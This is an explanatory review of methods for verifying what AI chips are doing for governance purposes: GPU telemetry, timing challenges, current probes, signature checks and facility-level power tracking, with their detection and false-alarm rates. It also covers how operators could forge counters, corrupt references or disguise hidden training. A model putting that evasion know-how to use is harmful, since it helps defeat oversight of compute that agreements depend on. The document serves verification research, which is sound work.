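Whether a verifier can believe telemetry depends on who runs the server. Rahman and Tajdari consider two cases. In one, a customer rents GPUs from a cloud company, which monitors them. The customer controls its own programs but not the underlying system, so the cloud company can read the counters itself. In the other, the party under inspection owns the hardware. Its own software reads and reports the counters, so it can report invented numbers instead.

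The second case is the one that matters for an agreement between states, or for a large developer with its own data centres. All of Rahman and Tajdari's accuracy figures depend on the readings being genuine. Getting genuine readings from a hardware owner would require chips that sign their telemetry and protect it from the owner's software. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) states that current commercial GPUs have no trustworthy way to monitor their use, and that someone with full control of the server can reset, forge or suppress the counters.

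An outside meter offers a partial check. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer with an RTX 5080 into a smart plug and compared the plug's readings with NVML's. For ordinary workloads, the power at the wall rose by 0.97 W for every extra watt that NVML reported. The agreement looks close, although one would expect a figure slightly above 1 because the computer's power supply loses some energy as heat. Individual readings were typically 38 W off the fitted line. A plug like this could expose a crude forgery of the power reading but not a subtle one, and it couldn't check the other eight readings.

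### Inferring a chip's load from timed tasks

Monfared and colleagues time the GPU's answers instead of using the chip's own readings. The verifier sends the GPU a task containing a fresh random number, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance, and measures how long a correct answer takes to arrive. If the GPU is busy with something else, the two jobs compete for the same circuits and the answer arrives late. The scheme is meant to work even if the operator controls both the server and the GPU's internal software.

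One of the tasks is a proof-of-work puzzle like those that Bitcoin miners solve. The GPU tries different inputs until it finds one whose hash falls below a target. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, the GPU needs 1/*p* tries on average. The solving times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so a single late answer is very weak evidence of a slowdown. Over *n* puzzles, the standard error of the average time is the mean divided by √*n*. A verifier therefore needs about 400 puzzles to detect a 10% slowdown at two standard errors.

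A sequential task has much steadier timing. The GPU repeatedly squares a very large number, and each squaring needs the previous result, so extra cores don't speed up the task. Both this task and the proof-of-work puzzle run on the GPU's general-purpose cores, but AI models do most of their arithmetic in tensor cores, circuits specialised for multiplying matrices.

To measure the load on the tensor cores, Monfared and colleagues use puzzles made of matrix multiplications. On an H100, the matrices had 32,768 rows and columns, so one multiplication takes about 7 × 10¹³ operations. The verifier doesn't have to repeat all of that to check the answer. In Freivalds' algorithm, it picks a random vector *x* of zeros and ones and tests whether

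$$A(Bx) = Cx,$$

where *C* is the GPU's answer for the product *AB*. If *C* is wrong, each round exposes the error with a probability of at least one half. Monfared and colleagues use five rounds, which leave at most a 1 in 32 chance of accepting a wrong answer and need about 2,000 times less arithmetic than the multiplication itself.

The researchers ran language models on the same GPU as the tasks to see whether the delays reflect real use. On a T4, a small data-centre GPU, a model with 7 billion weights delayed the proof-of-work puzzles more than one with 1.1 billion. On the H100, larger models also caused longer delays in the matrix puzzles. The delays in the sequential task depended on which cores each model's software used. A verifier could in principle combine the tasks to learn that a chip is busy and which of its circuits are in use.

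Monfared and colleagues also designed a test of the GPU's memory. The verifier has the GPU store a large block of random data, 60 gigabytes in the H100 experiments, and at unpredictable moments asks for a hash that depends on it. The GPU can answer quickly if the block is still in its own memory, but if the data has moved to the server's main memory, it has to come back over a slower connection. Response times in the two cases differed by more than 350 milliseconds and did not overlap. A model with 72 billion weights needed so much memory that it pushed part of the block out, which visibly slowed the GPU's answers.

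Each method takes resources from the operator. In ten-minute trials, the tasks that ran continuously drew extra power, took up memory and noticeably slowed the language models. The memory test hardly affected power or speed, since it ran only occasionally, but it occupied most of the GPU's memory all the time. On an H100 with 80 gigabytes, a 60-gigabyte block leaves room for about 10 billion 16-bit weights. A verifier could hardly require that on a chip meant to serve a large model, so the test seems better suited to chips that the operator declares idle or lightly used.

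The experiments show that delays are correlated with load, but Monfared and colleagues set no threshold for how late an answer must be to count as suspicious. They therefore have no detection or false-alarm rates, and nobody can yet repeat the 1,000-chip calculation for their method. The competing jobs they describe were language models doing inference, so the results don't show whether training causes different delays. The company that declares only inference has already disclosed that its chips are busy, and a late answer would only confirm that.

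The verifier also cannot be certain which chip did the task. Monfared and colleagues propose tying each answer to the rounding errors in a GPU's arithmetic, which differ between GPU models. However, two H100s make the same rounding errors, so this method can show that an H100 produced the answer but not which one.

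## Current measured at a single GPU

A verifier can measure a GPU's activity without using the operator's software by clamping its own current probe around the GPU's supply cable. An operator who controls the server can forge a telemetry log without changing the job, but Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the operator has to change what the GPU does to change the current in the cable. The probe requires no new chip features, and Kimpson and colleagues note that a verifier could add such sensors to existing data centres.

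The probe also samples much faster. NVML's power reading updates about ten times a second, while Gargiulo and Kulp's probe took almost 10 million samples a second. Regular samples can only show cycles slower than half the sampling rate, so telemetry can't capture anything faster than 5 hertz, but this probe could capture changes of several megahertz. However, it gives the verifier one signal instead of the nine readings in the telemetry study, and it doesn't measure the steady level of the current.

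The main drawback is that the verifier needs physical access to attach a coil to every GPU it wants to monitor and to protect the coils from tampering. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that it would probably have to monitor the site continuously. A project budget on Manifund, a website where donors fund research, lists a coil at $150. Baker and colleagues use a price of $30,000 for an H100, so the company with 30,000 accelerators would need $4.5 million of coils for $900 million of GPUs. Recorders, secure housings and inspectors would probably cost much more than the coils.

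Scale is a bigger obstacle than price. Baker and colleagues think that precise checks may need one sensor for every data-centre AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions. They cite an estimate that NVIDIA would ship 1.5–2 million H100s in 2024 alone. The operator would also want to check the sensors for hidden functions by scanning them and taking a random sample apart.

The Manifund budget is for a follow-up to the telemetry study. The project will fit six RTX 3090 gaming GPUs with a current coil, magnetic and temperature sensors, microphones and a thermal camera.

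### A two-stage classifier

Gargiulo and Kulp tested how much a verifier could learn from the current alone. They made 930 five-second recordings of one H200, using 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion weights. For each model they made ten recordings of inference and ten of each of three kinds of training: full fine-tuning, low-rank adaptation (LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights), and training that adds up gradients from several batches before each update. The other 250 recordings covered 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting, Fourier transforms and an idle GPU.

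Each model's inference recordings used the same batch size and text length as its ordinary training, so the classifier couldn't tell the two apart by the size of the job.

The researchers reduced each recording to 30 numbers. Fourteen of them give the share of the signal's power in frequency bands from 20 hertz to 8 megahertz, and eight more describe the overall shape of the spectrum. The last eight come from the envelope, a smoothed version of the current. To calculate it, the researchers cut the recording into frames of 2 milliseconds and took the root-mean-square of the *n* samples *i*ⱼ in each:

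$$e = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} i_j^2}.$$

The envelope shows, for example, how regularly the work repeats and how much of the time the GPU is quiet. None of the 30 numbers depends on the absolute size of the current, so the classifier can't simply learn that training draws more. This might also help it work on other GPUs, but Gargiulo and Kulp had only one to test.

The classifier consists of two random forests. The first detects whether a recording shows AI work. If it does, the second classifies that work as training or inference.

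For the test, the researchers divided the recordings into five groups and kept all recordings of a given model in the same group. They trained the classifier on four groups and tested it on the fifth, so it had never encountered the models in the test. It labelled 97% of recordings correctly. A classifier that always answered "training" would have scored 55%, because more than half of the recordings were of training. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore also give the F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of a label's uses that are correct) and recall *R* (the share of a class that the classifier finds):

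$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Averaged over the three classes with equal weight, it was 0.955, so the high accuracy did not come only from the largest class.

The classifier's accuracy sets an upper limit on its false-alarm rate but doesn't give the rate itself. The classifier got about 32 of the 930 recordings wrong. Even if all 32 were permitted work that it labelled as training, the false-alarm rate would be 32 out of the 420 recordings of permitted work, or 7.6%. The true rate is probably well below that, since some of the errors must be of other kinds. But in the earlier example of 1,000 chips, a rate of 3% produced three false alarms for every true one, so a single five-second recording is weak evidence against an operator.

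### Most of the signal is slow

The probe was faster than it needed to be. Frequencies above 20 kilohertz contained less than 1.5% of the signal's power in every phase of training and in inference, and the phases differed most clearly below 200 hertz. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate by a factor of 256, to about 38,000 samples a second, the accuracy was still 94.6%.

The reduced sampling rate is lower than that of a computer's sound card, and it makes a large installation much more practical. At two bytes per sample, the full rate produces 1.7 terabytes of data per GPU per day, while the reduced rate produces 6.6 gigabytes. Telemetry would still be too slow, because ten readings a second can show cycles only up to 5 hertz, and 200 hertz is 40 times that.

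The 30 numbers describe a whole recording, so an event that takes up 1% of it barely changes them. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a test that looks for the brief dip in current at a single optimizer update. They measure the depth of the dip as

$$d = 1 - \frac{\min_t \bar{e}(t)}{\operatorname{median}(e)},$$

where *ē* is the envelope averaged over 20 milliseconds. During steady work *d* is close to 0, and it would be 1 if the current signal vanished completely. If the forests label a recording as inference but it contains a deep dip with mostly low-frequency content, the test changes the label to training. The researchers chose the limit for *d* so that the test relabelled none of their inference or non-AI recordings. Deliberate disguise reduced the forests' detection rate to 48–88% in the hardest case, and the dip test raised it to at least 98%.

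Two features of the recordings limit how far these results apply to a working data centre. Every training recording contained at least one complete optimizer update, and the researchers shortened some training cycles to make them fit. A very large model can take longer than five seconds per step, so a verifier would need longer recordings to be sure of catching an update. The inference recordings contained only prefill-style work and no decode.

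The 97% accuracy may also depend on details of the measurement. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reanalysed the same recordings at 200,000 samples a second with 25 similar numbers and reached 91%. The lower sampling rate probably explains little of the gap, since Gargiulo and Kulp reached 95–96% at similar rates.

### Learning only the declared work

Kimpson's main experiment tested a signature check of the kind Scher and Thiergart proposed, in which the verifier records approved work and later looks for departures from it. Scher and Thiergart preferred this to an ordinary classifier for two reasons. First, signatures come from the monitored chips themselves, whereas a verifier would normally train a classifier on its own machines, and the operator's models, software and even chips may differ. Second, a dishonest operator would find it harder to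 disguise hidden work, because it has to look like one of the declared jobs, not just unlike training.

*Catch Me If You Can* (Copos and Peisert, 2020) applied a similar idea to supercomputers, identifying individual programs from a machine's power draw. The method had difficulty with noisy measurements, and the paper did not consider an operator who might try to hide what was running. Kimpson found no earlier experiment that tested a signature check with sensors outside the chip.

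Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by an H200, in 62 runs on several days. All the AI work used one small language model with 168 million weights. The declared work was decode, prefill and idling, and the other recordings contained training, hidden training and non-AI programs.

The first step is to describe the declared work. Kimpson cut the recordings into five-second windows, reduced each to 25 numbers, and fitted an isolation forest to 680 windows of declared work. This is a set of 500 random decision trees. Each tree repeatedly picks one of the 25 numbers and splits the windows at a random value. An unusual window tends to end up alone after only a few splits. The score of a window *x* is

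$$s(x) = 2^{-\bar{h}(x)/c},$$

where *h̄*(*x*) is the average number of splits it takes to isolate the window and *c* is the number for a typical one. A typical window therefore scores 0.5, and the score approaches 1 as the window becomes easier to isolate. The forest never receives an example of training.

Second, Kimpson set a threshold by scoring another 340 windows of declared decode and idling from a different day and taking the score that 5% of them exceeded, which was 0.629. At that threshold, the check flags any window that the forest isolates in fewer than about two-thirds of the typical number of splits.

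The last step is to monitor the current continuously. The monitor scores a new window every second and raises an alarm when three of the last five windows exceed the threshold. The alarm ends after five normal windows in a row. Neighbouring windows share four of their five seconds, so one odd moment can produce several flags. This can make false alarms more common than if the windows were independent, in which case a 5% chance of a false flag per window would produce three or more flags in five only about 0.1% of the time.

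On the test day, Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training, each lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes, within declared inference. The recording cut four of them short, and the monitor detected the other 188. In 47 of those, an alarm was already on when the episode began, probably left over from the previous episode. The median delay for the other 141 was 3.0 seconds, which is shorter than a window, so a window apparently looks unusual well before training fills it. The monitor still detected every episode with the threshold set anywhere from the top 1% to the top 10% of scores.

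### How much the single false alarm proves

The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours, including when the alarm occurred. The test included only 28.5 minutes of declared decode and no declared prefill. The company with 30,000 accelerators declares that it serves users, so decode matters most in its case.

No alarms in 28.5 minutes is compatible with quite a high false-alarm rate. If alarms occur at random at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of none in *E* hours is *e*^(−λ*E*). The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing none is

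$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{\ln 20}{E} = \frac{3.0}{0.475} = 6.3\ \text{per hour}.$$

At that rate, 30,000 GPUs would produce 189,000 false alarms an hour. The true rate could be far lower, but half an hour of data is too little to establish that. A verifier would need about 3,000 hours of decode without an alarm to establish that a GPU raises fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 hours. It could collect those hours in a day by monitoring 125 GPUs whose work it had confirmed. Even then, the company's 30,000 GPUs might raise up to 30 false alarms an hour.

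The narrow gap between the scores is another reason for caution. Windows of declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and training and non-AI work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The ranges overlapped only at the first window of each decode run. The hidden run that most resembled declared work scored as low as 0.658, and when Kimpson recalculated the threshold from random resamples of the calibration data, it came out as high as 0.641.

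### Reference recordings and test runs

The signature check depends entirely on its reference, the recordings of declared work that Kimpson used to fit the forest and set the threshold. Any declared workload missing from the reference sets off alarms. When Kimpson left out prefill, the check flagged every window of it, which is unsurprising since prefill and decode load a GPU very differently. When the reference contained only decode, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the GPU's idle time.

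A monitor like that is useless, but the verifier can see that something is wrong and fix it by recording the missing workload. It doesn't need a separate detector for each workload. With all three workloads in the reference, the same forest flagged only 1 of 170 prefill windows, but it had been trained on those windows.

The verifier also has to record the reference on more than one day. When Kimpson made references from about four minutes of a single decode run, they flagged on average 11% of the rest of that run and 29% of decode from other days. These references were very short and used a different flagging rule, so the 29% probably exaggerates the problem. The full reference, recorded over several days, flagged 5 of 850 decode windows from four different days, each the first window of its run. Idling was less stable, with the check flagging 0.1% of idle windows on one day and 9% on the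 next.

A corrupted reference is more dangerous because it can make the monitor miss hidden training without raising extra alarms on declared work. The absence of alarms therefore doesn't prove that the operator is honest. The verifier has to supervise the recordings, much as inspectors in nuclear warhead verification have to establish that their reference warhead is genuine.

Supervision requires the kind of access that sensors were supposed to make unnecessary. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may struggle to confirm that the chips are running the code they are reading. They suggest inspectors might have to live on site for a time, with limited communication with their home country. This access could reveal less sensitive information than it seems to, because Scher and Thiergart expect a model to produce much the same power pattern whatever it is writing about. Inspectors could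 watch it answer questions about sport and would not need to see its work on national security.

The verifier can also test the monitor by having the GPU run a workload known to be training and checking whether the monitor raises an alarm. Kimpson's working monitor flagged every window of ordinary training, while one that had failed silently flagged 0.17% of them, so a single test run would have revealed the failure.

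Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it. Ordinary training looks very different from declared inference, so a partly blinded monitor may detect it but miss hidden training that looks more like the declared work. Kimpson therefore recommends test runs that resemble the declared work as closely as hidden work might. So the verifier needs examples of training to test the signature check, even though the check doesn't learn from them.

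### "Training" or "undeclared"

Kimpson also ran a two-stage classifier like Gargiulo and Kulp's on the same recordings. It had been trained on labelled examples from the same GPU it was monitoring, the easiest case for a classifier.

| | Classifier | Signature check |
|---|---|---|
| What it learns from | Labelled examples of training, inference and non-AI work | Declared work only |
| Hidden episodes found | 188 of 188 | 188 of 188 |
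| Alarms in 28.5 minutes of declared decode | 3 | 0 |
| Alarms in 8.35 hours of idling | 0 | 1 |
| Share of time in alarm during undeclared non-AI work | 0% | 99.8% |
| What an alarm means | The GPU is training | The GPU is doing undeclared work |

Neither the detection results nor the false alarms favour either method. The classifier's three false alarms in 28.5 minutes amount to 6.3 an hour, the same as the highest rate the data allow for the signature check. The classifier was also at a disadvantage because Kimpson set both thresholds by the same 5% rule. Almost all of the classifier's scores for declared work were exactly zero, so the rule put its threshold at zero. A window that the first forest recognised as AI work was therefore flagged if even one of the second forest's 500 trees voted "training". A verifier could choose a stricter threshold but might then miss some training.

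The signature check and the classifier differ most clearly in how they respond to undeclared non-AI work. If an engineer at the company runs an undeclared fluid simulation on some of its GPUs, the signature check raises an alarm that stays on, while the classifier does not. That alarm is correct if the operator has promised to declare all work, but it wastes an inspector's time if the rule only limits training.

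An alarm from the signature check doesn't show how likely the work is to be training, and neither does a higher score, because training and non-AI work scored in the same range. An alarm also doesn't prove that anyone has trained a model, since the check flagged every window of a run that carried out the steps of training but discarded each update. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an investigation and may have an innocent explanation, such as a mistake or a necessary change of plan.

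A classifier's alarm is more specific, but the verifier can trust it only if the classifier was trained on work like the operator's. Kimpson rebuilt two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier from their recordings and applied them to the new recordings. The version built only from recordings of ordinary work labelled 2.4% of declared prefill as training, while the version that also used recordings of disguised training labelled 100% of it as training. All of these recordings came from the same type of GPU, and the verifier could not have told from either version which result to expect.

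Keeping the reference complete is the difficult part of the signature check. A company that serves many models under changing demand has far more to declare than one small model's decode, prefill and idling, and Kimpson did not test how the effort of recording grows with the length of the declaration. Copos and Peisert left open how a program's power pattern changes with its version, input and compiler settings. If each software update needs a new signature, inspectors will have to return often. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic, because they expect a large share of AI chips to run a fairly small number of popular models.

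Baker and colleagues suggest recording signatures on the verifier's own hardware, which would avoid some of these visits. But those signatures would also have to be valid for the operator's chips, and a hidden flaw in the verifier's hardware could distort them.

Both experiments used a single H200. A GPU in a large training run pauses during each step to exchange results with thousands of others, which a job on one GPU never does. Those pauses might make training easier to recognise, but they could also change the patterns that both detectors rely on. Kimpson's model is also tiny by current standards, about 1/6,000 the size of a model with a trillion weights.

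## Power measured at the rack or building

A coil on every GPU's supply cable gives a verifier fine detail, but a large site would need tens of thousands of coils. Further up the power supply, far fewer meters cover the same chips. Ardestani and colleagues describe a Meta data centre with 83,000 GPUs in five buildings of about 30 MW each. Each building has 12 main switchboards, which feed racks of 36 GPUs through smaller panels. A verifier could cover every GPU there with about 2,300 rack meters, 60 switchboard meters or five building meters.

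But the verifier gets a much less detailed signal. One of those switchboards supplies roughly 1,400 GPUs along with network equipment, ordinary servers and cooling, which draws more power in summer. The power equipment also smooths out fast changes. A GPU can change its power within microseconds, but its power supply holds the input current steady for one or two cycles of the mains, so a whole facility needs about 50 milliseconds to ramp up or down, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026). This smoothing erases much of the detail below 200 hertz that Gargiulo and Kulp found most useful at a single GPU, but the power swings of a large training run are slow enough to remain visible.

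### What the total load shows

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-class chips draw about 10 MW around the clock. An electricity company can see a load of that size, but can't tell from the size alone that the customer is an AI data centre. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also draw large, steady loads. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or an average of 75 MW each. That average is more than twice what the company with 30,000 accelerators would draw.

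Smaller sites are even harder to identify. A thousand chips draw about 1 MW, as much as a large hospital or hotel, and a hundred draw about 100 kW, as do millions of commercial customers in the US. Total load is therefore more useful when combined with other evidence, such as satellite images of cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that detected every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size.

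At a site that the verifier already monitors, total power draw shows roughly how many chips are working. If the company declares that two-thirds of its chips are switched off, a steady draw of 30 MW contradicts that declaration. To check a declaration that the chips are running inference, the verifier has to look at how the power draw changes from second to second.

### Why synchronised work stands out

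Measuring the combined power of many chips hides what each one is doing, but it makes synchronised work easier to notice. Suppose each of *n* chips varies by σ watts around its average. If the chips vary independently, the total varies by σ√*n*. If they vary together, the total varies by σ*n*. For 10,000 chips that each vary by 200 W, the total varies by 20 kW if they vary independently and by 2 MW if they vary together.

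NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* includes heat maps of GPU power, which look random for traditional data-centre work and striped for training. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) reports that inference does not create the facility-wide fluctuations that training does.

### Following a pulse that drifts

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a verifier could find this pulse with a single meter outside the operator's control. They had no recordings from a real facility, so they simulated one. A main job had 90% of the facility's peak AI power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs shared the rest. In half the simulations the main job was a large training run, and in the other half it was inference, as the operator had declared. The small jobs ran in both,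 so the detector had to find the large run's pulse among several weaker ones.

The simulated training run's power pulsed 0.5 to 1.5 times a second, dropping by about 30% while the chips exchanged results. Each step's length varied randomly by about 10%, and the average pace drifted over dozens of steps, as it does in real runs. The simulated inference had a steady load with random fluctuations and short bursts for incoming prompts, but no regular pulse.

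When the pace drifts during a recording, the energy of the pulse spreads over many frequencies, so the obvious test of looking for a sharp peak at one frequency no longer works. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a tracker that follows the pulse's frequency as it changes. Other researchers had developed this method for sonar and later applied it to gravitational waves.

The tracker cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping slices of 16 seconds. For each slice, it calculates how strong the signal is at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz. It then takes the natural logarithm of each strength relative to the median for that slice. A value of 0 is therefore typical, and a value of 3 means about 20 times the typical strength. This small example has three slices and three frequencies:

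| Frequency | Slice 1 | Slice 2 | Slice 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0000 Hz | −0.2 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| 0.9375 Hz | 0.5 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.8750 Hz | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

A path picks one frequency in each slice. Its score is the sum of the values along it, minus one point for every row it moves up or down, divided by the number of slices. In symbols, the tracker looks for

$$V = \frac{1}{n}\max_{k_1,\dots,k_n}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{n} L_j(k_j) - \sum_{j=2}^{n}\lvert k_j - k_{j-1}\rvert\right],$$

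where *L*ⱼ(*k*) is the value in slice *j* and row *k*. The path that climbs from the bottom left to the top right scores (3.0 + 3.1 + 2.9 − 2)/3 = 2.33. The best path that stays at one frequency scores only 1.3. A test for a fixed frequency would therefore miss most of this pulse, while the tracker finds it.

Random noise also produces strong values, but they jump between rows. Suppose the strongest values are 1.2 in the bottom row, then 1.3 in the top row, then 1.1 in the bottom row again. A path through all three moves four rows and scores (3.6 − 4)/3 = −0.13, so following the noise gives a low score. In one of the simulated inference recordings, the best path scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

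With 36 slices and 23 frequencies there are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths, far too many to check one by one. The Viterbi algorithm, which gives the tracker its name, avoids this by keeping only the best path to each cell. In the table, the middle cell is worth 5.1 points if the path comes from below, 3.6 if it comes from the same row and 1.9 if it comes from above. The algorithm keeps the 5.1 and discards the others, because any longer path through that cell scores highest if it starts that way.

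### Detection rates and the meter they need

Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of the simulated inference recordings caused an alarm. The tracker detected every undisguised training run when the drift was small or moderate, and 96% of them when it was extreme. A test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with no drift, but only 59% with slight drift and 23% with moderate drift.

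A 1% false-alarm rate is still high for a meter that runs all day. There are 288 five-minute recordings in a day, so each meter at a compliant site would raise about three false alarms daily. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the recordings. They compared each score with those of 5,000 simulated compliant recordings and calculated *p*, roughly the share of compliant recordings that scored at least as high. Each recording then contributes a factor

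$$e = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}},$$

and the verifier multiplies the factors together as the recordings come in. An unremarkable recording with *p* = 0.5 multiplies the total by 0.71. One that scores higher than all 5,000 multiplies it by 35. The alarm goes off when the product passes 1,000, so two such recordings in a row, or ten minutes of obvious training, are enough. At a compliant site, the chance that the product ever gets that far is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days of compliant work, there were three false alarms.

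That guarantee again assumes that the recordings are independent, so it would fail if a permitted but unusual rhythm lasted for weeks. Kimpson and colleagues advise a verifier to calibrate the test on recordings from the site itself. Those recordings would have to come from a time when the site was known not to be training models.

In the same simulations, the most effective disguise kept 13% of training runs hidden for a full day, but in small-scale experiments it nearly doubled the computation that training needed.

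The meter itself can be modest. It has to take at least two readings a second and average each one over no more than half a second. The averaging time matters because a meter that averages over τ seconds shrinks a pulse of frequency *f* by the factor

$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi f\tau)}{\pi f\tau}\right|.$$

For one pulse a second, averaging over half a second leaves 64% of the swing, while averaging over a full second removes it entirely because every reading covers exactly one cycle. In the simulations, one-second averaging cut the detection rate to 32%. Two readings a second were enough only because the simulated meter didn't filter out cycles too fast for its sampling rate. Without that filter, a 1.3-hertz pulse shows up as a false 0.7-hertz pulse, which the tracker can still follow. A meter with such a filter would need about 3.4 readings a second.

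The power readings that operators already collect may not meet this standard. The power supplies in Meta's racks average their readings over one second, and the site's software logs the result only every few seconds. Ardestani and colleagues compared the power supplies' readings with those from an oscilloscope and from sensors on the panels, and found that the power supplies consistently overestimate the power. A verifier would probably need its own meters, or access to faster ones that the operator installs for other reasons. Choukse and colleagues recommend that data centres continuously analyse the frequencies in their power draw to protect the grid, and a meter built for this could also serve a verifier.

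The tracker's frequency range could be a bigger problem for the largest runs. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts the length of a training step at one to ten seconds, and Choukse and colleagues mention power drops tens of seconds apart. A six-second step gives 0.17 pulses a second, below the tracker's minimum of 0.3. A verifier can lower that minimum but would also need longer slices, because a 16-second slice contains fewer than three six-second steps. The 96% figure applies only to runs with pulse rates in the simulated range.

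### Simulated power and misleading rhythms

Every detection rate for the tracker comes from simulated power. The training part of the simulation follows Ko and Zhu's model, whose parameters come from published measurements, though Ko and Zhu could compare its output with real facilities only in a general way. The inference part has less support, because Kimpson and colleagues built it from what is known about serving software and did not check it against measured power. They deliberately made the inference noisy by treating the whole facility as a single server instead of many independent ones whose fluctuations would partly cancel. This probably makes the test harder than a real site would be, unless the load on real servers rises and falls together. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* notes that nobody can confirm the power signatures of real facilities without the operators'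 proprietary data.

Experiments on one chip can't replace measurements at the rack or building. Kimpson and colleagues found that the repeating cycle of training changed a single A100's power draw of about 370 W by only a few watts, because a single chip doesn't have to wait for others.

A more basic limitation is that the tracker detects a rhythm, which loads other than training can also produce. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that trained no model, including a non-AI program that ran in a loop, a power controller that switched up and down, and inference requests that arrived at regular intervals. They also gave the verifier three classifiers, which used up to eight features of the recording or the shape of the waveform. All three separated ordinary training from ordinary inference perfectly, but each also labelled at least 97% of the recordings of each misleading load as training.

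Better statistics wouldn't solve this, because a detector that uses only the power trace can't distinguish two loads that produce the same trace. The result partly reflects the test design, though, since several of these loads were simulated training that the researchers had changed slightly or not at all. It shows that such loads would cause false alarms, but not how common the loads are. The company with 30,000 accelerators might well run one. Kimpson and colleagues mention that servers reserved for prefill, or large batches of offline inference, could also develop a training-like cycle.

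Power equipment also produces oscillations that could confuse the tracker. The A100's power controller produced a cycle between 0.31 and 0.45 hertz whenever the load varied, which is inside the tracker's range. This should matter less on a large site, because the controllers on different chips aren't synchronised. With 10,000 chips, their combined cycle would be about 100 times as large as one chip's, while a synchronised training pulse would be 10,000 times as large as one chip's. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* reports that the US electricity company Dominion traced an oscillation of about 14.7 hertz, which lasted two hours, to backup power units in a data centre. That is too fast to confuse this tracker, but Dominion needed the facility's owner to confirm the cause.

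A verifier could keep a list of known rhythms for each site, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments, but making the list would require access to the equipment. The verifier would also need to know about any permitted training, such as fine-tuning or small training runs, because its pulses can also set off the tracker and don't show how much computation a run has used.

### Evidence from real machines

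Researchers have recognised programs from the power draw of real supercomputers, although not AI training. For *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert put one meter on a rack of 36 servers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which had ordinary processors and no accelerators. The meter took 120 readings a second while the rack ran each scientific test program 50 times. A random forest trained on these readings could distinguish the programs.

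With one program running at a time, the forest identified three of the ten programs perfectly and three more with F1 scores of about 0.9 or higher. It identified another program only 3% of the time, mostly because two programs drew such steady power that their recordings looked alike. Copos and Peisert then added recordings together to imitate several jobs on one rack. Average accuracy fell with each added job, and false alarms increased more than missed programs. But the forest still recognised one program that drew a lot of power with 93% precision and recall when recordings of ten others were added. This fits the simulations of training, in which a large job stood out from a background of small ones.

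Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues tested the same idea on a single IBM server, with meters at the wall socket, in *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures* (2021). They reached an F1 score of 98% on six programs that always ran with the same settings. The score fell to 85% in another test, where they used versions of the programs that divide the work differently and varied the number of parallel processes. Accuracy improved when they gave each number of processes its own label. A verifier that relies on recorded signatures would therefore probably need a new signature whenever an operator changes how a job is spread over its chips. Like Copos and Peisert, they tested only programs that the classifier had already learned.

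The best evidence about AI training is production data from Microsoft and Meta. Choukse and colleagues measured racks of H100s, and Ardestani and colleagues measured a cluster that filled a whole site, so the pulse reaches meters well away from the chip. GPUs draw more than half of a server's power, and the other equipment doesn't mask the pulse. Neither group tested a detector, so they give no false-alarm rate, and a verifier doesn't know how often a real inference site would show a similar pulse.

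### What power smoothing does to the signal

Operators smooth the pulse to protect the grid. NVIDIA notes that power plants can take one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand. Regular swings are especially dangerous because they can match a natural frequency of the grid or of a generator's shaft. In January 2019, a faulty generating unit in Florida caused grid oscillations with a driving force of about 200 MW that stopped only when the unit went out of service. Choukse and colleagues warn that the swings of large training jobs could be much greater. Electricity companies may therefore limit how fast a data centre's load can change and how much it can vary at critical frequencies.

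Smoothing methods affect a verifier differently. A built-in feature of NVIDIA's GB200 keeps a GPU's power above a chosen floor. The floor can't exceed 90% of the chip's rated power, and brief peaks can reach 110%, so swings of up to 20% of rated power may remain. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, the 90% floor increased the energy used by their recorded training job by 10.5%. The tracker might still find the smaller pulse, because it compares the pulse with neighbouring frequencies and doesn't depend on its absolute size. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a filter that removed half of the signal around the pulse barely affected detection, while one that removed at least 90% near one hertz cut detection to between 45% and 63%.

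Filler computation like Meta's can go further and remove every visible pulse, although Meta's engineers didn't look for faint remnants of the rhythm. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a similar program that the company uses on real training jobs. Oracle prefers software partly because the power-smoothing feature built into some newer NVIDIA racks wears out after one or two years of use. Choukse and colleagues are less worried about wear, but they agree that the GB200 feature has a limited life.

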